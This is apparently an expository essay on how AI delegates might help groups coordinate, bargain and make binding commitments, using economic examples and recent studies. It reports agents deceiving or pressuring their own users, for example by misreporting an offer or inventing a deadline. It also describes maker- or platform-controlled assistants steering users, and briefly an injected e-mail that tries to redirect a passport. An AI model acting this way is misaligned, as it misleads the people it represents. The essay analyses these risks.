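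### Who chooses the equilibrium

An assistant in that position can help its users out of a trap, but it also lets whoever controls it choose which equilibrium they end up in. Suppose the students could move to either of two rival platforms, one worth 10 to each of them and the other worth 8, and the assistant's maker has a deal with the worse one. The assistant tells everyone to go there. A student who expects the others to obey gets 8 by following them, 0 by staying and −5 by going to the better platform alone. She should follow them even if she knows that the advice is bad for the group and that everyone else knows it too, so the maker doesn't need to deceive or threaten anyone. The maker can also keep the students where they are by having the assistant never mention leaving, and they probably wouldn't notice.

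Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, raise the possibility that AI advisers will influence which equilibrium people reach, and note that users don't directly control an adviser's preferences. They argue that a system rewarded for seeming helpful during a conversation may recommend something new too readily. Such an assistant might oversell leaving the current equilibrium, even without a corrupt deal.

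Disclosure would help somewhat, but advice that only some people follow can be worse than none. In *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007) had pairs of students choose among three options that paid each student 6, 5 or 4 if their choices matched and nothing if they didn't. With no advice, all 20 players chose the option worth 6. When the experimenter recommended the one worth 5, half of the 18 players who received this advice switched. At those rates, randomly paired players would average about 2.75 each, less than the 4 they would get if everyone chose the worst option.

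The researchers then added a third person who earned money only if the pair matched on the middle option. Without advice, 61 per cent of players chose that option, apparently out of fairness. The share was 63 per cent when the third person recommended it and 81 per cent when a neutral outsider did. Players seem to have ignored the advice when they knew the adviser stood to gain. The groups were small, with 18 to 32 players each, but the result suggests that an assistant would lose influence if it had to reveal its maker's deal. Disclosure would also weaken good advice from an assistant with something to gain, and it wouldn't help if an assistant hid the deal. Even with disclosure, a student who thinks most of the others will follow the advice still has a reason to follow it.

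Users could instead set the assistant's goals. If all 70 told it to find the platform that was best for them and could inspect its comparison, they could see that recommending the worse one broke their instructions. But their goals often won't determine which platform it should recommend. If 35 prefer one platform and 35 the other, either recommendation serves their stated wish to move together, so the assistant's maker can pick the one it likes. Immorlica and colleagues also describe an assistant that weighs a user's stated wishes against penalties its designer has built in, so a user may have to misstate her wishes to get the result she wants.

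A stricter rule would let the assistant recommend only exits that its users had already endorsed. It could secretly ask all 70 about each platform and date, publish the totals, and name a day only if enough of them had approved that exact plan. The maker could no longer send them somewhere they had rejected. Publishing the total would also make users more likely to follow the recommendation. As with pledges, the assistant should wait for well over 60 approvals before naming the day.

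This seems the best of the three replies, but somebody still has to decide which exits to ask about and count the answers. If the maker does both, it can leave the better platform off the list or misreport the vote. The users could require the assistant to ask about any exit that, say, ten of them proposed, and let an outside auditor check the count. They would also have to decide whether the 30 students who don't use the assistant get a vote, since most of those students' classmates would leave the platform on 1 March and the 30 would have received no advice.

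## AI delegates that find partners and negotiate terms

When all 100 students want to switch to the same platform on the same day, one message to everyone may be enough to move them. Students in a real class are likely to want different things. Some may want good group chat and others no advertising, and a few may agree to switch only after exams or if somebody helps them transfer their photos. Somebody then has to find out which students could leave together and settle terms that suit them all. An AI delegate, meaning an AI system that searches, negotiates or commits on behalf of one person or group, might do this for each student.

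### What it costs to make a deal

Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, people could settle many conflicts by bargaining privately, regardless of who started with the legal right.

In the earlier example of the class, 60 students would gain 10 each by leaving the old platform and the other 40 would lose 20 each. If the 60 are free to leave, the 40 can pay them to stay. Giving 12 to each of the 60 costs 720, or 18 for each of the 40, and everyone is 2 better off than if the 60 had left. If the 60 instead need the others' consent, they can offer at most 600 for it, less than the 800 the others would lose, so they stay. The class remains on the old platform under either rule, and the rule affects only whether the 40 have to pay the 60.

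In practice this bargain would probably never happen. If each of the 40 had to talk to each of the 60, they would need 2,400 conversations, which would take 400 hours at ten minutes each. Each of the 40 would also rather let the other 39 pay.

### The case for cheap bargaining

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI delegates could remove most of these costs. In one of his examples, a parent's delegate quotes diesel lorries a high price to enter her street because her child has asthma. A lorry's own agent either pays the fee or takes a detour, whichever costs less. If a neighbour in labour needs the road, everyone's delegates immediately lower the price. In another example, the delegates of 10,000 residents jointly quote one price for a factory's extra pollution. Automatic escrow and reputation systems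 would enforce small agreements, with the courts as a backstop.

Krier would keep some decisions out of the market. Questions such as the character of a neighbourhood could go to a vote in which everyone counts equally, and the state would still have to ban catastrophic weapons. He also concedes that starting rights matter more than the simplest version of Coase's argument implies, because a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply to get cash. Starting rights matter in the class too, because if the 40 who like the old platform can't afford 18 each, the others leave and the class as a whole is worse off.

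In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already collapsing these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect delegates to compare thousands of options, hold many negotiations at once and make better matching methods practical. One such method, published by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley in 1962, pairs people so that no two of them would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. It requires everyone to rank their options, and few people will rank thousands. A delegate might work out the ranking from a paragraph about what its user likes.

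But Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall, partly because delegates can interfere with one another. AI has made job applications easy to write, and employers now struggle to sort through them. If each of the 100 students' delegates sent an exit proposal to every classmate, they would send 9,900 proposals. A proposal would also no longer show that its sender cared enough to write it. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for posts or limiting them, which would make posting somewhat harder again.

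### Finding partners without exposing them

A matching service would have to learn what the students want without revealing it to the old platform, or to one another too early. Designers have sketched a service that could do this, and for the students it might work as follows.

1. Each student lets her delegate read whatever she chooses, such as her messages and chatbot history. It writes a private profile of what she wants and asks her about anything it is unsure of.
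2. The delegate enters a wish in a registry that other delegates can search but not browse. Hers might be for a platform with group chat, after 1 June, if 59 others come.
3. When enough wishes fit together, the registry tells the delegates that a group is possible and what it would do, but not who is in it. (The elimination procedure for conditional pledges could find the largest such group.)
4. Interested students let their delegates disclose more in stages, perhaps their year of study and then their names, with each stage waiting until enough of them have agreed to it.

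Even a count of matching wishes can reveal what one person wants. If the registry reports 44 on Monday and 45 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that a particular student joined on Tuesday can guess her wish. The registry could reduce this risk by reporting only whether the total has reached 60. It would also have to keep out false wishes, which the old platform might enter to find out who plans to leave. No level of secrecy is perfect, because secrecy protects users from spying but also helps criminals find accomplices.

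Asking a question can also reveal something about the person asking. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears what the employer will infer. If every applicant's delegate asks every lawful question and passes on only the relevant answers, the question reveals nothing about her. Similarly, if every student's delegate asked about every possible exit, asking wouldn't mark anyone as a rebel.

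### Negotiating through a neutral mediator

Suppose the registry finds 60 students who want to leave, but they are split into two groups of 30 that disagree about the platform and the date. Members of the first group gain 6 from getting their preferred platform and 1 from getting their preferred date. Members of the second group gain 1 from the platform and 6 from the date. Tossing a coin over each question would give everyone 3.5 on average, but if the first group chooses the platform and the second chooses the date, everyone gets 6.

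Finding this trade requires knowing what each group cares about most, which neither may want to reveal to the other. In the design for automated negotiation, each student speaks openly to her own delegate. The delegates tell a neutral mediator in confidence what their students want and would accept. The mediator looks for terms that suit everybody and proposes them without revealing either side's limits to the other. Each delegate then takes the proposal back to its student and explains what she would be giving up, and she decides whether to accept.

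The designers acknowledge that AI systems are not yet secure enough for high-stakes negotiations of this kind, and that people will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. A group that cares little about the platform might pretend to care a great deal, to win a concession in return for giving way. Better engineering can't fully solve this problem.

### Worthwhile deals that secrecy blocks

Nora wants to move to an app that is useful to her only if her friend Joel moves too. The move is worth either 10 or 2 to her. It costs Joel 8 if he has years of photos to transfer and 0 if he doesn't. Each of them knows only their own number and thinks the other's two possible numbers are equally likely. Nora can pay Joel to move.

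| Joint gain from moving | Joel's cost is 0 | Joel's cost is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The move is worth 10 to Nora | 10 | 2 |
| The move is worth 2 to Nora | 2 | −6 |

They should move in every case except the bottom right. If they did, their joint gain would average (10 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 3.5.

However, both have reasons to lie. If the move is worth 10 to Nora, she can say it is worth only 2. They will still move whenever Joel's cost is 0, which is half the time, and the procedure can't charge her more than 2, since someone who really valued the move at 2 would refuse to pay more. Lying therefore gains her at least 8 half the time, or at least 4 on average, and she will be honest only if honesty gains her as much. Similarly, if Joel's cost is 0, he can say it is 8 and collect at least 8 whenever the move is worth 10 to Nora.

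Each of them has this temptation half the time, so a procedure that keeps both honest must give them an average of 2 each, or 4 together, but the move produces only 3.5. No procedure can make up the difference, whether the friends haggle themselves or send ideal delegates to an ideal mediator.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general result in 1983. If a buyer's and a seller's possible values vary continuously and overlap, no procedure can complete every worthwhile deal when each side knows only its own value, either can walk away and no outsider adds money. Exceptions exist when only a few values are possible. If Nora's lower value were 4 and Joel's higher cost 6, the joint gain would average 4.5, and giving both of them a reason to be honest would cost only 3. Simple procedures can also do fairly well. In the original example, a fixed price of 2 would bring about the move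 whenever Joel's cost was 0, for an average joint gain of 3.

Nora and Joel can already talk as much as they like, so making communication easier can't help them. An outsider could help by contributing an average of 0.5. A delegate could also help by proving its user's number, for instance by letting the mediator check how many photos Joel has. AI may therefore be more useful for verifying claims than for haggling, although Joel would have to give it access to his files. The students in the coordination version don't have this problem, because nobody there needs to be paid.

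### Holdouts

A deal that needs everyone's consent also gives each person a chance to hold out for more. Suppose a rival platform offers the class 1,000 if all 100 students move, and each would accept as little as 5. That leaves 500 to share. But any student could demand 505, since the other 99 need only 495. If two students each demand 300, the total comes to 1,090, which is more than the platform offered, so nobody moves.

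Easier bargaining doesn't make these two less essential, and delegates might even prolong the standoff. Shahidi and colleagues note that bargaining models usually assume people are impatient to finish, whereas a delegate can negotiate for months with little effort.

Krier proposes a bargaining club. Homeowners facing a developer would each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software would turn these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. He says exaggerating wouldn't raise anybody's payment, but this is true only if no member's figure can affect the payment. If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same, the payment has to match the highest figure, so the person who names that figure can push the payment up. The club could prevent this by fixing the payment in advance, say at 10 per member. But then, in a club of 100, one member who really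 needs 11 would block a deal that the other 99 would have accepted for 5.

He also proposes charging each person a recurring fee in proportion to the price they claim. At 5 per cent, a student who demanded 505 would owe about 25 each time, which would discourage bluffing. But the fee would also fall on people who honestly put a high value on staying, and somebody would need the power to collect it. A threshold seems a better remedy where possible, because if 80 students are willing to leave and the move needs only 60, no single student can hold up the others.

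### Delegates left to trade among themselves

In an experiment published on Alex Imas's blog, Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could trade without money. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. It succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted. Barter worked with only a few agents, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempted trades succeeded.

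One reason is that the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from 28 pairs among 8 agents to 66 among 12 and 4,950 among 100. An agent may also have to acquire something it doesn't want, then swap it for something it does. A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped less than the researchers had hoped, and the agents never began using the IOUs as money. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted.

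The blog post doesn't show how much better newer models would do, and the researchers assumed that the exchange worked perfectly. Still, the agents failed at a task that a simple institution made easy. The students' delegates may likewise achieve little by contacting one another in pairs, but much more if they all use one registry or one contract.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) showed that AI delegates could already handle small purchases between colleagues in a friendly market. The AI company recruited 69 of its own employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its Claude models interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them in a shared chat channel without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Of those surveyed, 46 per cent said they would pay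 for such a service. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

### What happens when people can use a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a trading game played by 243 people in groups of three. Players held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and took turns proposing swaps. Everyone played one game with each kind of help, always from the same model. An adviser recommended moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves that the player could not change. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

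| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |

Another 21 per cent of players preferred no AI. The changes are relative to groups without AI, which achieved 53.7 per cent of the possible gains in an earlier experiment (*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 2025).

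The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive but not conclusive. If delegates made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 3 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent after allowing for the researchers having tested three kinds of help. Players who could use the delegate but never let it make an offer also earned slightly more on average than players who let it make one.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter". People with an adviser changed 29 per cent of the offers it drafted, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and people with a coach mostly ignored it. But accepted AI offers were about equally good in the adviser and delegate games. The games differed more in the offers people made without AI, which were better when delegates were available. Good delegates may have improved the whole market, or the better bargainers may have chosen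 to play for themselves. The adviser also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving people less time to think.

People may have good reasons to keep control even if they get less as a result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small, equal swaps can build trust, which matters more among classmates than among strangers in a short game.

AI can also help a group by chairing its discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi and colleagues, 2026), groups discussed how to divide a real $7,200 donation among nine charities, and groups that agreed more closely got a greater say in the final split. According to *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), AI facilitation rarely improved consensus in this trial and an earlier one, although participants liked it.

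Liu and colleagues then compared two AI facilitators in groups of three. One followed instructions that people had written for each task, while the other followed general rules that an AI system had derived from earlier conversations. In a negotiation over real money, about 90 per cent of groups formed a team, whichever facilitator they had. The facilitator with the general rules spoke a quarter less often, and participants reported less friction with it. Every group had a facilitator, so the comparison can't show that either one helped people agree. None of these trials required people to abandon an arrangement that trapped them.

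### Whether the delegate knows what its user wants

Shahidi and colleagues point out that some preferences are much easier to explain to an agent than others. Someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things and be unable to list them all. Leaving an app for a month is more like selling a house, and choosing a permanent replacement is more like buying one. In Project Deal, one agent judged its user's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

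In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild replies to Shahidi and colleagues that critics should compare delegates with real people, who often don't know what they want either. A delegate that asks good questions may help its user find out. He also argues that a misunderstanding does much more harm when a delegate is completing a transaction than when it is searching for options. A cautious student could let her delegate look for partners freely but require it to ask her before agreeing to anything.

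Keeping the user involved also has a drawback, because it seems to help an agent win a bigger share of the deal more than it improves the deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, with another model playing the user. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7 per cent more for the user's side than agents that had only a written description of the user's wishes. The gains were largest in games about a price or a sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Access to a user made no clear difference in the two games where both sides could gain by swapping items they valued differently.

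In 14.3 per cent of the games, agents also misled or pressured their own users. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Another said it would close the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour didn't correlate with how much the agents earned, so a student couldn't detect it from the terms she got.

A delegate can also fail by giving away its user's secrets or by yielding to an ultimatum. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) warns against testing only for leaks, because an agent that refuses every request would pass despite being useless. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), earlier attempts to improve loyalty through instructions and training reduced one of these faults but worsened the other. A student's delegate has to tell the registry enough about her wish to leave the platform to find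 her a group, while hiding that wish from the platform.

### Better and worse delegates

Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each employee in two practice runs of its market. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker model did. The median price was $12. Employees hardly noticed the difference, and they rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one run and the weaker in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

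Skill in instructing a delegate may matter too. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found that results varied at least as much when AI agents negotiated as when people did, and that the results depended heavily on who had designed the agent. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025). In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. This may be because Claude interviewed every participant, which would have helped those who were bad at giving instructions.

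Unequal delegates would do little harm in the coordination version, where everyone who leaves gets 10. In the free-riding version, the students with the best delegates could negotiate places among the 40 who stay behind and get 12. Krier suggests public vouchers that would give everyone a basic delegate, but wealthier students could still buy a better one.

### Delegates that serve the platform

The old platform may offer the students its own delegate. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, call this a "bowling-shoe" agent, because the platform provides it just as a bowling alley provides shoes. Such an agent is convenient and has detailed knowledge of the platform, but it may steer users towards what suits the platform's owner. A student who asks it to find 59 people to leave with is asking it to act against the owner's interests. The alternative is a "bring-your-own" agent,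 which works for its user across many sites.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that agents controlled by platforms are the likely default, since platforms already have the users, data and money. An agent that had learned a student's habits over several years would also be hard to give up, which could give her a new reason to stay on the platform. Kapoor et al. want people to have advocates that answer only to them and run on their own devices or in a private cloud. Rothschild is more optimistic that the market will move towards agents that consumers control, but he warns that platforms could keep their power by preventing outside agents from communicating with the agents and services on the platform.

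A loyal delegate would still have to reach the other 99 students, and the easiest place to reach them is the platform they want to leave. Platforms already use lawsuits, technical rules and terms of service to block outside agents. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call for public access to computing power and independent models, open standards that let agents work across services, and regulation that stops platforms from excluding competitors. If agents can't operate on the platform, the students may need to build their registry elsewhere and persuade one another to join it, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

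## Commitments that AI agents can make binding

Suppose the students' delegates have found 60 students who can leave together, and the 60 have agreed on a platform and a date. In the coordination version of the example, they need only trust one another. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each student would still do better by breaking her promise, so the agreement will probably fail unless something binds them to it.

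A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that the person who made it will keep it, even if she later would rather not. A commitment device gives them that reason by preventing her from breaking her promise or penalizing her if she does. Deposits, fines and legal contracts are familiar examples, and they can also make threats credible. AI agents could use some devices that people can't, because an agent is a program, and other programs can inspect its code or block its actions.

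### Three devices for two players

Two students, Maya and Tom, can each help the other revise. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 2 to the other. If each starts with 1 point, they end up with 2 each if both help and 1 each if neither does. If only one helps, the helper ends up with 0 and the other with 3. Whatever Tom does, Maya ends up with 1 more point if she doesn't help, and the same is true for Tom. So neither helps, although both would prefer that both did. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and not helping "defecting".

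Suppose each of them sends a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can then be sustained by a simple program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both students send this program, each gets 2. If Maya sends anything else, Tom's program defects and she gets at most 1. Theorists call this a program equilibrium, because neither student gains by sending a different program. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 against such a program.

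Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, point out that this rule is fragile, because Tennenholtz's program defects if the other program differs from it at all, even if the other always cooperates. Caspar Oesterheld described a more robust program, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5 per cent, Maya would get 1.1 on average by always defecting against it, compared with 2 by cooperating.

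A mediator here is a neutral party or program that players can authorize to choose their actions. It is more powerful than an adviser, whose suggestions can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Maya and Tom's mediator follows a public rule. If both delegate to it, it cooperates for both of them, and if only one does, it defects for that one. When Tom delegates, Maya gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting on her own. When Tom defects on his own, she gets 1 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse for her than defecting, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because neither player gains by delegating if they expect the other to defect.

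A contract works by changing the payoffs. Suppose Maya and Tom agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. If Maya cooperates, she gets 2 whatever Tom does, because he either helps her or pays her. If she defects, she gets 1. When Tom cooperates, she pays him 2 out of her 3, and when he defects too, the fines cancel out and she keeps her 1. Any fine above 1 makes cooperating the better choice for Maya, whether Tom cooperates or defects.

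| What Maya gets | Tom does his part | Tom defects regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No device: she cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| No device: she defects | 3 | 1 |
| Programs: she sends Tennenholtz's program | 2 | 1 |
| Programs: she sends one that always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Mediator: she delegates | 2 | 1 |
| Mediator: she defects on her own | 1 | 1 |
| Signed contract: she cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Signed contract: she defects | 1 | 1 |

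Once both have signed the contract, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But if Tom won't sign, Maya gains nothing by signing, so "neither signs and both defect" is still an equilibrium of the whole game. A small refund bonus for a lone signer would remove that equilibrium, as in a dominant assurance contract.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *CoopEval*. If everyone prefers some outcome to an existing equilibrium, a suitable mediator or contract can make that outcome an equilibrium too. In a social dilemma, however, universal defection remains an equilibrium, so these devices turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. The problem is fairly mild, because a player who delegates to the mediator or signs the contract loses nothing if the others don't.

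For the students, a mediator could be a program that closes their accounts only once 60 of them have given it access. This provides the enforcement that an assurance contract lacks in the prisoner's dilemma version. But like that contract, it binds only those who join, and each student would still rather be one of the 40 who don't.

### Conditional plans backed by deposits

Gudmundsson and Hougaard study a simpler kind of program than Tennenholtz's. It reacts to what the other players do and ignores how their programs are written. In a prisoner's dilemma, only four such programs exist: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, or do the opposite. If Maya and Tom both choose to copy, they could both cooperate or both defect, since either outcome fits their programs. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player expects the fitting outcome she likes best, which for both Maya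 and Tom is mutual cooperation. Maya then has no reason to switch to always defecting, because Tom would copy her and both would defect. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

The plans would run as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single party controls. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out by rules nobody can change afterwards. Each player would submit her plan with a deposit equal to the most she was willing to pay. Another program would then find an outcome that fitted all the plans, make the payments and return the rest of the deposits. The elimination procedure for conditional pledges works in much the same way, but doesn't hold anyone's money.

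Suppose four students can each put between 0 and 10 into a common fund, and every 1 in the fund gives each of them 0.5. If all four put in 10, each ends up 10 better off. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the others' average contribution, rounded down to a whole number. If three students do this and the fourth always puts in 0, the three students' contributions fall from 10 to 6, then 4, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the free-rider gains nothing.

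Rounding up is more generous but doesn't work, because it gives a student a reason to undercut the others. If she always put in 9, the other three would each round an average of 9.67 up to 10, and she would gain 10.5 instead of 10.

The theory comes with a sketch of how to implement it, but no tested system. It also doesn't rule out bad outcomes, since with four or more players, suitable plans can support any outcome. The sketch deals with money, so the students could use it to share the cost of a new platform, but leaving the old one is not something they can deposit.

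### Agents that must prove they are keeping an agreement

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes a way to bind an agent's other digital actions, such as booking a hotel or sending a document. The parties write their agreement in a formal language, including conditions that must always hold and a goal that ends the contract once it is met. The agent runs inside a closed environment, the Airlock, and can reach the outside world only through tools that the Airlock controls. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep the conditions true. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

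In a worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. Later the agent receives an e-mail with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases a €300 fee, which the family can't withhold. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

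Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed conditions hold throughout, whatever the agent tries, even if it is malicious. The parties don't have to trust the agent, but they do have to make several other assumptions:

- The proof checker and the Airlock work correctly, and the agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.
- The formal description of each tool covers everything the tool might do, such as adding a fee to a payment.
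- The records match the world. A hotel that has confirmed a room, for instance, must actually keep it.
- The formal conditions express what the parties want. A contract could require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match.

The paper's definitions and proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, and the code is published. The paper leaves to future work the task of measuring whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether contracts capture what people mean. It covers only one agent under one contract, so binding 60 students' agents to one another would require extending the theory.

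### How language models use these devices

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models would use binding devices well. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas in every combination. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Maya and Tom's. In another, two sellers could undercut each other. In a third, an investor had to trust a partner to share the returns, and in the fourth, three players could pay into a common fund.

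Besides mediators and contracts, the researchers tested repeating the game with the same partner, and changing partners each round while showing each player its new partner's record. For mediators and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players voted and then played under the winning design. The table gives payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

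| Device | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Partner's record and its past partners' records | 23 | not measured |
| Partner's record only | 32 | not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Without a device, the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players averaged 1.10 points with no device, 1.83 with a mediator and 1.84 with a contract. Full cooperation would have given them 2. Mediators did worse than contracts overall because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. The figures in the last column are high partly because models that used the devices badly became rare.

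Many of the models' designs were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. This rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games. In the common-fund game, 94 per cent of contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, compared with 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, only 50 to 67 per cent of most models' contracts made cooperation stable. One good proposal was often enough, since the whole group could vote for it.

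The ranking changed in a stag hunt, which resembles the coordination version of the students' problem. The models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 with no device, 4.33 with a contract, 4.71 with a mediator, and about 4.9 when they could see their partners' records. GPT-4o and Qwen3 did no better with contracts than with no device, possibly because contracts were too complicated for them. A group whose members only lack confidence that others will cooperate may therefore not need binding commitments.

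### Promises without enforcement

The devices in CoopEval always worked as described. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) only told the models that a device existed. Its 1,535 scenarios cover high-stakes dangers such as arms races, and six models played them with and without a description of each device. Without a description, the models chose the best action for the group 62 per cent of the time. Describing a binding commitment raised this by only 3 percentage points, while describing a "mediator" raised it by 31.

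That mediator only gave each side private advice, which shouldn't sway a purely self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma. The large gain therefore probably came from the models taking the advice as a cue about how to behave, rather than from a change in their incentives. The gain is weak evidence about mediators that act for their users.

Commitments also backfired in one kind of game, Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. When the models learned that the other side had committed to swerving, they often went straight, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent. A promise to give way lets the other side take advantage, so it should be conditional on the other side giving way too.

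### What a contract leaves out

Even an enforced contract covers only behavior that someone can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., 2026) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which players also chose between high and low effort. The contract could punish defection but had no information about effort. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, negotiated contracts, and a coding agent turned some of the contracts into programs that enforced them. The table shows how often players reached the best joint outcome.

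| | Told to be selfish | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written contract, not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Contract enforced by code | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, selfish agents cooperated about 82 per cent of the time but reached the best outcome less than half as often, because they kept to the contract while saving on effort. Models given no instruction about selfishness did as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one. Enforcement therefore matters mainly for agents told to put their own side first, and many users will presumably give that instruction.

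Huang and colleagues conclude that agents need to care about others as well as have good contracts. They support this with a theorem that some welfare is always lost when a contract cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions. But the theorem assumes that in some situations no available contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and the loss follows almost immediately from that assumption. It is also unsurprising that the prosocial agents succeeded, since Huang and colleagues measured the same thing they had told those agents to pursue. They acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit a prosocial group.

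Their other experiment shows a risk of binding a group too tightly. The agents shared a fishing pond and could agree on enforceable quotas. When the fish regrew at a fixed rate, groups with enforced contracts caught less in total than groups with none, because the agents set the quotas too low. They renegotiated in only 12 per cent of rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. The students would likewise need a way to change their agreement if the new platform turned out worse than they expected.

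### Binding people as well as their agents

In these experiments, a program could record every move and apply every fine. What people do outside a computer is harder to check, which is also a problem for conditional pledges. A program that has closed a student's account can't easily detect whether she has opened another under a nickname or reads the old platform on a friend's phone.

Somebody then has to report what happened, and the contract binds people only to the report. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, such as a particular AI model, whose verdict counts as the truth. This settles disputes but doesn't make the verdict correct. (Governments would face a similar difficulty in checking whether an AI company had really slowed down.)

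Commitments require larger deposits when checks are less reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a student who secretly stays gains 2. If the program always catches her, a deposit slightly above 2 is enough to deter her. If it catches her one time in ten, the deposit must be above 20. Suppose instead that the check catches half of those who stay but also wrongly accuses one in 20 of those who leave. The deposit then has to be above about 4.4, and an honest student loses about 0.22 on average. Sharing forfeited deposits among the other students gives them a reason to make false accusations, but without a share they may not bother to report a friend.

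A student can also switch her agent off, change its instructions or use a different one. Suppose Maya's program checks that Tom's code matches its own and outputs a promise that she will help him revise. Neither program can make her turn up. To bind her, the commitment has to be backed by something she can't take back by switching the program off, such as a deposit that a third party holds. The Airlock uses a similar design. It holds the money itself and can issue a refund without the agent's help.

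*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems to surround agents, including commitment devices and ways to link an agent to the person it acts for. The link would matter for the students because, without it, a student could replace an agent that had broken its promises with a new one that had a clean record. If the others could trace the agent to her, they could refuse to deal with her or take her to court, although a lawsuit would seldom be worthwhile over a social media account.

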